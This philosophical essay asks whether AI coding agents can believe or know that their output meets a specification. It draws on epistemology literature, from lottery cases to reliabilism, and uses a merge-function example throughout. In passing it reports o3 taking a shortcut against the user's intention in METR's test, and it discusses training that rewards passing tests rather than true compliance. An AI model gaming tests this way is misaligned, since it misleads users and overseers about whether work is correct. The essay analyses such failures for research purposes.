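An agent's belief that its output complies could be the statement it prints, a representation inside its network, or a stable disposition to act as if the output complies. These usually occur together in people, but a machine can easily have one without the others.

Suppose a coding agent has written the `<` version and reports that it meets all four clauses. A probe that has worked well on other merge functions reads the agent's activations and gives a 10% chance that the function complies. When the agent then uses the function in a program that prints account balances, it adds a line to put tied payments back in the right order. Its statement is evidence that it believes the function complies, but its activations and its next action are evidence that it believes the opposite. If it had left out the extra line, its action would also have been evidence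 that it believes the function complies, and only the activations would have been evidence against this.

Real systems show similar splits, as when o3 told METR that its own shortcut went against the user's intention.

The printed statement is the weakest of the three candidates. A one-line script can print "all requirements met" after every run. People can also state well-founded truths without believing them. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but if knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know it herself. A model that reports compliance only because training rewarded such reports could be in the same position, even when the report is true.

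### The case for machine belief

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think the evidence for representation is strong and leave the question about dispositions open.

Philosophers have proposed five conditions for an internal state to count as a representation. The state has to carry information about its subject and help cause the system's behaviour. It has to take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and its structure has to mirror the structure of what it represents. Finally, a selection process such as evolution must have shaped it.

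Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. That alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because the activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They had also left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and the model played equally well in those.

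Researchers could run the same test for compliance by finding the activations that distinguish `<=` functions from `<` functions, editing them, and checking whether the agent changes its report or rewrites the operator. If it does neither, the agent isn't using that information, and it would be odd to call the information the agent's belief.

On theories that include the selection condition, what a state represents depends on what selection favoured it for. If the reward came from ten test merges without ties, training favoured states that track whether a function passes those ten tests. The agent's internal "yes" might then mean "this will pass", which is true of the `<` version. In that case, the agent would have a true belief about the tests, but not about compliance with the specification.

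As for dispositions, interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Coding agents fit this description fairly well. They break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, which is naturally explained by a belief about the state of the code and a desire to satisfy the specification. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agent's goals come from a prompt, that each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones, and that training and instructions may produce competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

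They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. One possible reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. That would be enough for our purposes if the agent's verdict were stable within the session, since the belief that this function complies only has to last as long as the task. But an agent that approves the function when asked "Does it comply?" and rejects it when asked "Does it break any of the clauses?" has no stable disposition towards either verdict.

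Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this does not rule out belief, because models still adapt to what they read within a session. An agent that changes `<` to `<=` after seeing a test with a tie fail is adapting in this way.

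### Pritchard's argument from lack of understanding

Pritchard asks whether users should trust generative AI in the way they trust a person. Someone who deserves that trust has to present information that they believe to be true. He argues that generative AI can't do this because it has only learned to mimic human reasoning and doesn't even understand the language it uses. It can't believe what it presents, and it can't disbelieve it either, so in this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar. (He has a separate argument that generative AI is an unsafe source.)

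The condition on trust concerns users, so it doesn't apply when a system judges its own output. But belief still requires understanding. An agent that doesn't understand what it means for tied payments to keep their order can't believe that its function preserves that order.

The more doubtful premise is that these systems understand nothing. Pritchard supports it mainly by citing other work, some of it from 2019 and 2023, and acknowledges some dissent. Work that old is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Knowing how a system was trained also isn't enough to know what it learned. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it learned to track a board it had never seen. The proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues trained could typically identify the real flaws in its own failed proofs, and it couldn't have copied those from its training data.

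Pritchard could answer that real understanding requires more than good performance, perhaps conscious experience. Test results would then not count against his premise, but he would also need to argue that belief requires that kind of understanding.

The evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules, that some models learned "A is B" without learning "B is A", and that GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. Most of these results come from 2024, and they suggest patchy understanding more than a complete lack of it. An agent might handle ties correctly when asked about payments "with the same date" but get confused when asked about "equal keys". It would then be hard to say whether the agent believes that clause 2 holds.

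Pritchard allows that future AI might really understand its outputs. He doubts that agentic AI will, because people usually describe it as an extension of generative AI.

### Five definitions of knowledge and a survey

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. They counted a model as believing a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

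| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, coherent belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that rules it out | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model believes it, and people can at least partly make out a rationale | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
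| Knowledge as a basic state | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | The model probably has true, coherent beliefs about the claim and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

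Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so by the definition that requires coherence, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by the justified-true-belief definition, because it could explain the classification correctly, and by the prediction definition, because mammals mostly don't lay eggs.

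Many people would give the same three answers, which suggests that the coherence requirement is too strict. Taken literally, it also implies that nobody could know anything without believing every mathematical truth, a problem Halpern and Pucella noted in the standard logic of knowledge. But a weaker version is useful for the merge function. A user can ask the agent what the function returns for two payments from 3 May, one from each list. If the agent answers that the second list's payment comes first, it accepts a claim that implies the function doesn't meet the specification, even if it reported that the function does.

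The "knowledge bank" definition, by contrast, is too permissive. As Fierro and colleagues formalise it, what a model knows doesn't have to be true, and on an extreme reading a model knows whatever it outputs, including that the `<` version complies. They advise against using this definition.

Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know anything. About 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists answered, so small differences mean little, and the answers about "now" refer to the models of 2024.

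### A separate concept for language models

In the same survey, 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists thought that knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of language-model knowledge. Such a concept could avoid the dispute about belief, but it would still have to exclude a model that picked `<=` at random, because otherwise knowing would mean no more than being right.

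Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is responsible for all the outputs that follow the rule. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. If Budding is right that they can, one state might explain how a model handles ties in every merge function it writes, and the random picker would have no such state. But tacit knowledge of how to treat ties isn't a judgement that a particular function complies, since a programmer who knows the rule can still type `<` by mistake.

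Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that models believe anything, because he regards believing as committing oneself under uncertainty. He suggests calling their answers knowledge anyway, in the pragmatic sense that a text contains knowledge. He also argues that this knowledge doesn't guide a chatbot's behaviour and that more training of the same kind won't change that. The behaviour of o3 in METR's test fits his argument. The proof-writing model is a counterexample to the general claim, since it revised its proofs in response to its own assessments, although the surrounding program prompted it to.

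### Evidence for the user, with no content

A more radical view is that AI outputs don't mean anything but are still useful evidence for the people who read them. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, attribute this view to Alfred, an imaginary AI engineer. A program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. Alfred says that the number doesn't mean that Lucie is a credit risk, but that the bank should take it into account simply because it comes from highly reliable software.

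Alfred suggests that any meaning a program's output has comes from the programmer. Cappelen and Dever imagine a prankster who changes the message of a skin-cancer program from "Malignancy chance = 73%" to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If Alfred were right, this change would turn the program into very bad legal software. Alfred then retreats to the view that a program only has to cause the right actions, as when a pedestrian detector beeps and the driver swerves. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also use such programs to learn things, which requires the outputs to have content. They prefer theories on which that content can come from the system's causal history, but they admit that they haven't refuted Alfred.

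Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a similar conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean no more than an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence. Readers supply what they call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, and can gain knowledge that way.

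Both arguments are about what users can get from a program, but they clearly apply to the system's own verdict too. If the agent's report has no content, "all four clauses met" is like a green light on a machine. When the function reverses ties, the report is misleading but not false. On this view, the agent knows nothing about compliance, though a user who knows its track record might. One could also say that the agent and the user know it together, because the agent supplies the signal and the user supplies its meaning. If an agent writes, approves and installs a function overnight, nobody knows that it complies until somebody reads the log. That sounds strange, but a failed test can still block a bad function before anyone reads the log.

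### Flint's difficulty with correspondence

Perhaps a system knows a fact if its internal state corresponds to that fact. The independent researcher Alex Flint explored this idea in a series of posts, including *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), which asks what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. But correspondence is far too common to be enough for knowledge. A standard measure of correspondence is mutual information, which is how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) compares two go-karts. One uses a camera to model each turn and plans ahead. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, but records everything its sensors pick up. The second has more mutual information with the track, yet seems to know less about it.

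The merge function is an extreme case of this. Once the code and *S* are in the agent's context, they determine whether the function complies. The agent's state therefore corresponds perfectly to the facts before the agent has checked anything, but so does a file on a disk that contains the same text. Requiring a decoder that can extract the answer doesn't solve the problem, because a powerful enough decoder could work out the answer itself, like a probe that has learned the rules of Othello.

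Flint then tries to define knowledge by its effect on action, and imagines freezing the world just as a go-kart enters a right turn and swapping in a left turn. The planning go-kart will do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it has already committed to turning right. The other go-kart will bump into the wall as usual. On this definition, the loss in performance measures how much the go-kart had learned about the track.

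We could try the same thing on a coding agent by secretly replacing a function it wrote and approved with a version that drops records. An agent that relies on its verdict will build on the faulty code, while one that never reached a verdict and tests the function before each use has a good chance of noticing. This experiment detects commitment to the original verdict whether or not that verdict was true, so it is a better test of belief than of knowledge.

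Flint rejects this definition too, using the example of a ship that sinks after its crew has accurately mapped a coast. Nobody ever acts on the map, but it would be odd to deny that it contained knowledge. Such cases are less of a problem for belief, because an agent that reaches a verdict just before its session ends was still disposed to rely on it.

### What depends on belief

An agent's belief that its output meets the specification is therefore most plausibly a representation of compliance that the agent would act on for the rest of the task. Current coding agents may well have such representations, but nobody has shown that they represent meeting the specification rather than just passing the tests.

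If AI systems have no beliefs, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent based its belief on the test results, whether new information should have made it give up that belief, whether the belief is true by luck, or whether the agent knows that it knows.

Many of these questions also apply to a reward model treated purely as an instrument. It only returns a score, so people are unlikely to credit it with beliefs, but its users still need its error rates and likelihood ratios. They can ask whether the score would have been lower if the function had reversed ties, and whether a trivial change to the code's layout would have changed the score. As with similar questions about a thermometer, the answers help determine whether the person reading the score knows that the output complies.

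## Is a high probability of compliance enough?

Suppose an AI system correctly believes that a function it wrote meets its specification, and the system's evidence makes this 99.9% probable. Many philosophers would still say that the system may not know it, depending on where the 99.9% comes from.

### One faulty function in a thousand

A developer takes 1,000 correct merge functions and breaks one at random by changing its `<=` to `<`. She tells the system what she did, but not which function she changed. The system hasn't read function 417, so on its evidence the probability that this function complies is 99.9%. If the function does comply, does the system know that it does?

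This is a version of the lottery problem. Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, observes that we don't think we know that a given lottery ticket will lose, yet we claim to know many ordinary things that imply its holder won't suddenly become rich. Pritchard asks readers to imagine someone who tears up a lottery ticket without checking the result, because it was so unlikely to win. Most people would be appalled, and would say that this person didn't know it was a losing ticket.

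A logical argument also suggests that high probability isn't enough. Suppose a true claim counts as known whenever the evidence makes it at least 99% probable, and anyone who knows several claims can combine them and know the result. The system then knows, of each of the 999 unchanged functions, that it complies. By combining these claims, it knows that all 999 comply. Since it also knows that one of the 1,000 is faulty, it can work out which one the developer changed. But it has no evidence about which one that is, and the probability that those particular 999 all comply is only 0.1%. Dropping the requirement of truth makes things worse, because the system would then "know" that all 1,000 functions comply and also that one of them doesn't.

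So either a high probability isn't enough for knowledge, or knowledge about separate outputs can't always be combined. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, are tempted to say that people can know a ticket will lose. Anyone who agrees has to limit when knowledge can be combined, which is awkward because engineers combine it whenever they infer that a program works from knowing that each part works.

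Denying knowledge in lottery cases also casts doubt on everyday knowledge. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Knowledge and Lotteries* points out that drivers in effect enter a lottery whenever they park, and that the "winners" have their cars stolen. If nobody can know that their ticket will lose, it is hard to see how anyone can know where their car is. Likewise, an engineer who claims to know that tonight's merge will run correctly may be relying only on the odds against a rare hardware fault.

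### The Blue Bus case

Courts also hesitate to rely on odds. In 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one and drove on. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. A civil claim must be more likely true than false, and hers evidently was, but she lost both at trial and on appeal. As the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the appeal judge conceded that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour her claim, but ruled that this wasn't enough.

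In the version philosophers discuss, the Blue Bus Company owns most of the buses in an area, and this is the only evidence about whose bus caused an accident. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sets the company's share at 70% and compares this evidence with the word of an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time. Courts will accept the eyewitness's word but typically not the market share, although the risk of error is the same. Hardly any philosopher now defends holding the company liable. According to the philosopher Lewis Ross, that view is heretical in recent discussion, though some philosophers accept statistical evidence with a tiny chance of error, such as DNA matches.

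Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern in lotteries. One person holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and knows only the odds. Another holds a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance, but reads the winning numbers in a newspaper and sees that they don't match. Allowing for misprints, the chance that this second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people say that the newspaper reader knows their ticket lost, but that the person who knows only the odds doesn't know theirs did.

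We can draw the same contrast with merge functions. Suppose 90% of a system's functions comply, and the system runs one of them through a test that all compliant functions pass but only 0.9% of faulty ones do. A pass raises the probability of compliance to 99.9%, the same as for function 417, but here the system has examined the function it is judging.

Philosophers disagree about why this matters. One proposal is that a belief based only on the odds could too easily have been false. Another, which Enoch and colleagues credit to Martin Smith, concerns whether a mistake would need explaining. A court that relied on the 70% market share expected to be wrong 30% of the time, so a wrong verdict needs no explanation. If the court relied on a witness who was wrong, the mistake does need one, such as poor light or a lie. Similarly, if function 417 turns out to be the faulty one, that needs no explanation,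 because one of the functions had to be faulty. But if a faulty function passed the test, an engineer would look for a bug in the test.

### A grader that goes by the odds

Some graders are accurate only because most outputs comply. A grader that approves every output judges 99.9% of the developer's functions correctly. One that passes 99% of compliant functions and 1% of faulty ones is right only 99% of the time, but its verdicts are far more informative. Its pass has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it raises the odds of compliance from 999:1 to about 99,000:1. A pass from the grader that approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

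In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) gives a medical example. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will usually be right, even if its outputs have little or no connection with the disease. He compares relying on such a model to relying on the Blue Bus Company's market share, which can produce many true beliefs without producing knowledge.

Vandenburgh writes about what users can know, but the comparison also applies to a system's own judgement. A system that reports compliance because its outputs usually comply has the same evidence as a user who knows its track record, and neither has examined this particular output. The system can usually examine it by reading the code or running a test.

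### Knowledge as a requirement for stopping and acting

Vandenburgh thinks the lack of knowledge matters even when a model is very accurate. The Blue Bus Company's market share isn't enough for a court to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they can close an inquiry or act on its result. Trusting a model means accepting its outputs without further inquiry and acting on them, so he concludes that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He also appeals to Timothy Williamson's view that people should believe only what they know.

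*Must We Act Only on What We Know?* quotes a principle from Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action*. Under this principle, when a choice depends on whether some claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it.

Lottery tickets provide an argument for this principle. Suppose someone offers a ticket holder one cent for a ticket before the draw. The holder could reason, "This ticket will lose, so it's worth nothing, so I should take the cent." This is clearly bad reasoning, and the principle can explain why: the holder doesn't know the ticket will lose. A coding agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that function 417 complies, so a test with a tie would pass, so running one would waste a second. If it knows only the odds, it can report that the function very probably complies, but it shouldn't use compliance as a premise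 for skipping the test.

The principle applies to AI systems more directly than the argument about trust does, because an agent has to decide when to stop testing and whether to release its code even if nobody trusts it.

### The decision-theoretic reply

On the standard picture in decision theory, which Hawthorne and Stanley oppose, knowledge plays no part in rational action. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

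Suppose releasing a compliant function gains 1, releasing a faulty one costs *L*, and holding a function back gains and costs nothing. If the probability of compliance is *p*, then

expected value of release = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

With *p* = 0.999 and *L* = 500, this is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, so the system should release the function. With *L* = 2,000, it is 0.999 − 2 = −1.001, so the system should hold it back. The break-even point is *L* = 999. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the system knows that the function complies.

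The system can use the same method to decide when to stop checking. Suppose it can run a perfect test at cost *c* and release the function only if it passes, which gives an expected value of 0.999 − *c*. If *L* is 500, releasing the function untested is worth 0.499, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.5. If *L* is 2,000, the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.999.

Decision theory also explains why it is a mistake to sell the lottery ticket for one cent. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize of $500, a ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Someone who sells it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose is treating a 99.9% probability of losing as if it were 100%.

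The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that people constantly make reasonable decisions without knowing which option is best. They choose one with a good chance of success and fairly small downsides, and they don't deserve blame if it goes wrong. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* likewise argues that something short of knowledge can justify acting.

Enoch and colleagues are also sceptical about the practical value of knowledge. They ask readers to choose the criminal justice system their children will live under. System A convicts people only when it knows they are guilty, or meets some similar standard. System B has no such requirement, but it is less likely to convict the innocent. They think choosing System A would be "epistemological fetishism". Someone choosing between graders should probably agree. If a grader that provides knowledge lets through two faulty functions in every 1,000,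 and a grader that relies on probability lets through only one, a user who just wants working functions should choose the second grader.

They nevertheless find that statistical evidence can give people bad incentives, which is a practical reason to distrust it. Driving more carefully won't change a company's market share, so a court that relies on market share gives the company no reason to drive carefully. This is especially relevant to training, where a grader that approves everything gives the same reward whether or not the output complies. Training on its verdicts therefore does nothing to encourage compliance, and the high rate of compliance that made the grader accurate may not last.

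This reasoning can guide a system only if the system acts on its probabilities, which current agents don't always do. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested how language-model agents respond to fabricated evidence about questions they have no way to answer. Adding more of this evidence raised their rate of committing to a decision by 48 percentage points, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50%. A developer who looked only at the stated probabilities would have missed the change. Decision theory can still be right about what agents should do, but a developer who wants an agent to hold functions back when *L* is 2,000 may need a separate program to apply the rule.

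### What the probability rests on

Defenders of knowledge reply that a probability has to be based on something. The system based its 99.9% on the developer's statement that she had changed one function. If she had changed two, the odds that function 417 complies would be 998 to 2, or 499 to 1, and with *L* = 500 the system should hold it back. So the system needs to be entitled to rely on her statement. Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what that person knows. If so, even an agent that acts on probabilities depends on knowledge, because the relevant probability is the probability of compliance given everything the agent knows.

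A decision theorist can respond by assigning probabilities to the number of faulty functions as well. If the system is 90% sure that there is one and 10% sure that there are two, the chance that function 417 is faulty is 0.11%. The odds of compliance are then about 908 to 1, which is still high enough for release. But the system also needs a basis for the 90%. Eventually it has to rely either on something it can treat as evidence or on degrees of belief it merely happens to have. If any degrees of belief will do, a system that is certain of compliance for no reason should release its function however large *L* is, and that can't be rational.

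Something therefore has to separate evidence from guesses. It may not have to be knowledge, since a reliable source might be enough. Even if knowledge is required, the system needs to know how many functions the developer changed, not that function 417 complies, so the reply doesn't weaken the case for releasing that function at *L* = 500.

Martin Smith explains how Williamson's view of evidence might account for the preference for eyewitnesses. If an eyewitness's testimony lets someone know what happened, that fact becomes part of their evidence, and its probability rises to 1. By the same reasoning, if a passed test lets a system know that its function complies, the probability of compliance becomes 1. The expected value of releasing the function is then 1 even if *L* is a billion, which is hard to accept when 0.9% of faulty functions pass the same test.

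### Knowledge that depends on the decision

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, takes a middle position, on which what someone knows depends partly on the questions they are trying to answer. Roughly, a person knows a claim only if taking it for granted wouldn't change the right answer to any of those questions. Suppose the system is deciding whether to release function 417. If it takes compliance for granted, it should release the function. With *L* = 500, it should release it anyway, so it may know that the function complies. With *L* = 2,000, it should hold the function back, so it doesn't know, although its evidence is the same. (This is only a necessary condition, so the system might lack knowledge at *L* = 500 for some other reason.)

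Whether a high probability is enough for knowledge depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the possible gain, so it can fall short even when little is at stake. In one of Weatherson's examples, Darja can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination. She has read it in a reliable book, but she can also look it up online first. If the time and effort of looking it up are worth one cent to her, she should do so unless she is more than 99.98% sure. She is only 99.9% sure, so she doesn't know the date. Likewise, an agent that could test its function in a second may not know that the function complies until it has run the test.

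The account also explains why it is odd to infer "this is so" from "this is 99.9% probable". If we take for granted that function 417 complies, the probability that it complies is 1. So a system can't know that the function complies while it is working out the exact probability, if the right answer is 99.9%. The account also offers a way to handle combining assumptions about many functions. Weatherson compares a professor who may turn down either of two requests, but not both. Similarly, a system might be allowed to take for granted that any one function complies, but not that all 1,000 do.

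Weatherson doesn't think expected utility is the whole of rational choice. Suppose a player wins $50 for picking a true sentence, and the options are "2 + 2 = 4" and "13 × 17 = 221". Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so the expected winnings are equal. But a player who hasn't done the multiplication should pick "2 + 2 = 4". Compliance is also a mathematical question once the system has the function's code, so standard probability theory can't assign it a probability of 99.9%. Decision theorists need something like Halpern and Pucella's impossible worlds to allow such probabilities.

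The main objection to the middle position is that knowledge seems to depend only on things like the quality of one's evidence. Under the middle position, two agents could write the same function and run the same tests, one for a hobby project and the other for a bank, and only the first might know that its function complies. According to the review of *Knowledge and Lotteries*, this is the main drawback of a similar view that Hawthorne explores. Weatherson replies that every modern theory makes knowledge depend on something that looks irrelevant.

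Even if that reply succeeds, users face a practical problem. An agent for which *L* is 500 might know that its function complies and report this to a user for whom *L* is 2,000. The user shouldn't act on the report, and would have been better served by the probability and an explanation of where it came from.

### A demanding standard

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes standards for deciding when a claim about AI safety counts as "knowledge-grade". Navaie argues that in alignment research even a 0.1% failure rate could include a catastrophe, although most AI researchers would consider a 99.9% success rate excellent. The evidence for a safety claim should therefore be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and irreversible. Navaie cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only as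 an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the data to set such a figure.

Decision theorists would agree that the evidence should be proportionate to the possible loss, *L*. If *L* is a billion, the odds of compliance have to be better than a billion to one. Passed tests alone can hardly establish those odds, since it would take billions of tests.

Navaie's standards also include independent verification, which seems to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie alone assessed the papers, but the results suggest that fewer than about 28% of such papers cite one.

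These standards are for researchers' claims about AI systems, so applying them to a system's verdict on its own output extends them. A system's confidence in a function it wrote wouldn't count as independent verification, however well calibrated. Navaie also regards the 0.1% of cases that fail as more informative than the 99.9% score, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. For the developer's 1,000 merge functions, that would mean checking the code until someone finds the `<`.

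## What must hold besides evidence?

In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a short paper describing people whose beliefs are justified and true but don't seem to be knowledge. In one case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith has good reasons for his belief, but it is true only by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases are much older. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who see a mirage on a hot day, walk towards it, and find water there, hidden under a rock.

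Russell's stopped clock is another such case, and a test runner can fail in much the same way. Suppose a coding agent tries to run thorough tests, including ties, on its merge function. The test runner has crashed, and its screen still shows "all tests passed" from last week's run on a different function. The agent correctly concludes that its function complies, but the screen would have shown the same message if the agent had wrongly written `<`.

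Requiring that the belief not rest on anything false would rule out the agent's case, since the agent wrongly assumed that the message was about its own function. But it may not rule out every lucky belief, because some don't seem to rest on any inference. Suppose James sees a lifelike robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is right, because a real dog is hidden in the field, but he seems to have formed his belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything else.

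Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that justified true belief plus a further condition is still not enough for knowledge if a justified false belief could also meet that condition, because luck could make such a belief true without making it knowledge. For example, an agent might test its function thoroughly but miss one fault, which a formatting tool happens to remove before delivery. The agent's belief that the delivered function meets the specification would then be true, but only by luck, so it would not be knowledge.

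Philosophers have therefore looked for a closer connection between the belief and the truth. Five of the conditions they have proposed are especially relevant to a system's verdict on its own output. If it is doubtful whether the system has beliefs, the verdict can stand in for the belief. A system can meet some of these conditions without being able to tell.

### A reliable process

In his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman argued that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Several epistemologists later saw the paper as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. In the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, someone knows a claim if and only if it is true, they believe it, and a reliable process produced the belief.

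This condition handles lucky guesses well. A model that picks between `<=` and `<` at random is right only half the time, so even when it picks correctly, it doesn't know that it did. The condition also doesn't require the believer to give reasons. Fred Dretske thought this made it easier to explain how animals can know things, and it could do the same for machines.

The main counterexample is a case Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but most people judge that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing about any of the façades.

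Reliabilists also have to say which process counts, a difficulty Conee and Feldman raise in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a single belief about a computer on a desk, which comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at that particular place and time.

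The same problem arises for a model. Suppose its verdicts are right 95% of the time on all coding tasks, 90% of the time on functions that sort or merge, and 55% of the time when the order of ties matters. Its verdict on this merge function belongs to all three groups. If we narrow the process to this one verdict, its success rate is either 100% or 0%, from which we learn only whether the verdict is true.

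Jack Lyons's 2019 solution identifies a process by its algorithm and by the psychological variables that systematically affect how it runs. A language model uses the same network for poems and merge functions, so its processes would differ mainly in the variables, which might include the prompt, the sampling settings and the amount of text in its context. If accuracy drops when a prompt doesn't mention ties, the accuracy across all prompts is the wrong figure for this verdict.

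### When the lower error is the wrong guide

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, discuss agents that learn about the world by predicting their own sensor signals, so their argument applies directly to what the system itself knows. They used recordings of a person controlling a robot arm to train two predictions of its elbow motor's angle. Both predicted a sum of future angles in which each step counted 0.99 times as much as the one before, so the sum covered roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The predictions differed only in how the program represented the arm's situation.

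One prediction rose and fell before the angle did. The other only followed the signal, but had lower error both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

As a simplified example, suppose the elbow stays still for 95 of 100 steps and moves by 10 degrees at each of the other five. A program that always repeats the last angle is off by 10 degrees five times, for a total error of 50 degrees. A program that predicts every movement but is always off by 1 degree has a total error of 100 degrees, even though it is the only one of the two that gives any warning that the arm is about to move.

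Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy alone can't make a prediction knowledge. They point out that nothing in the world favours one set of situations for measuring accuracy. A reliabilist could fairly reply that they measured it over the wrong situations, since the program that foresees movements would be more accurate if only the moments before a movement counted. But this reply requires the reliabilist to settle which process and which situations matter.

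Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, found that such a choice can affect other predictions that depend on it. In a walled pen in Minecraft, an agent learned to predict whether it could touch something in front of it. One version of this prediction used the camera image, while the other had a single constant input and could only follow the touch sensor. The second version accumulated error more slowly. But the agent also had to predict what it could touch after turning left or right, and those predictions were badly wrong when based on the second version.

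A coding agent could have a similarly accurate but uninformative record. Suppose it predicts that its function meets its specification until a test fails, then predicts that it doesn't. If most of its functions comply, the agent will nearly always be right, but it will never detect a fault before the test does. Kearney and colleagues suggest examining the learning process to see whether the features a prediction uses are relevant to what it predicts.

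### Safety

A belief is safe, in a sense unrelated to AI safety, if it could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa's 1999 version requires that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. In Timothy Williamson's 2000 version, someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Duncan Pritchard considers the nearby possible worlds in which the person forms the belief in the same way, and requires the belief to be true in most of them and in all the very closest ones. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is nearby if little would have had to be different.

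The strongest case for the safety condition is Henry and the barn, because he could easily have looked at a façade and formed a false belief. Someone who reads a stopped clock could just as easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that Sosa and Williamson allow no false beliefs in nearby worlds, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones.

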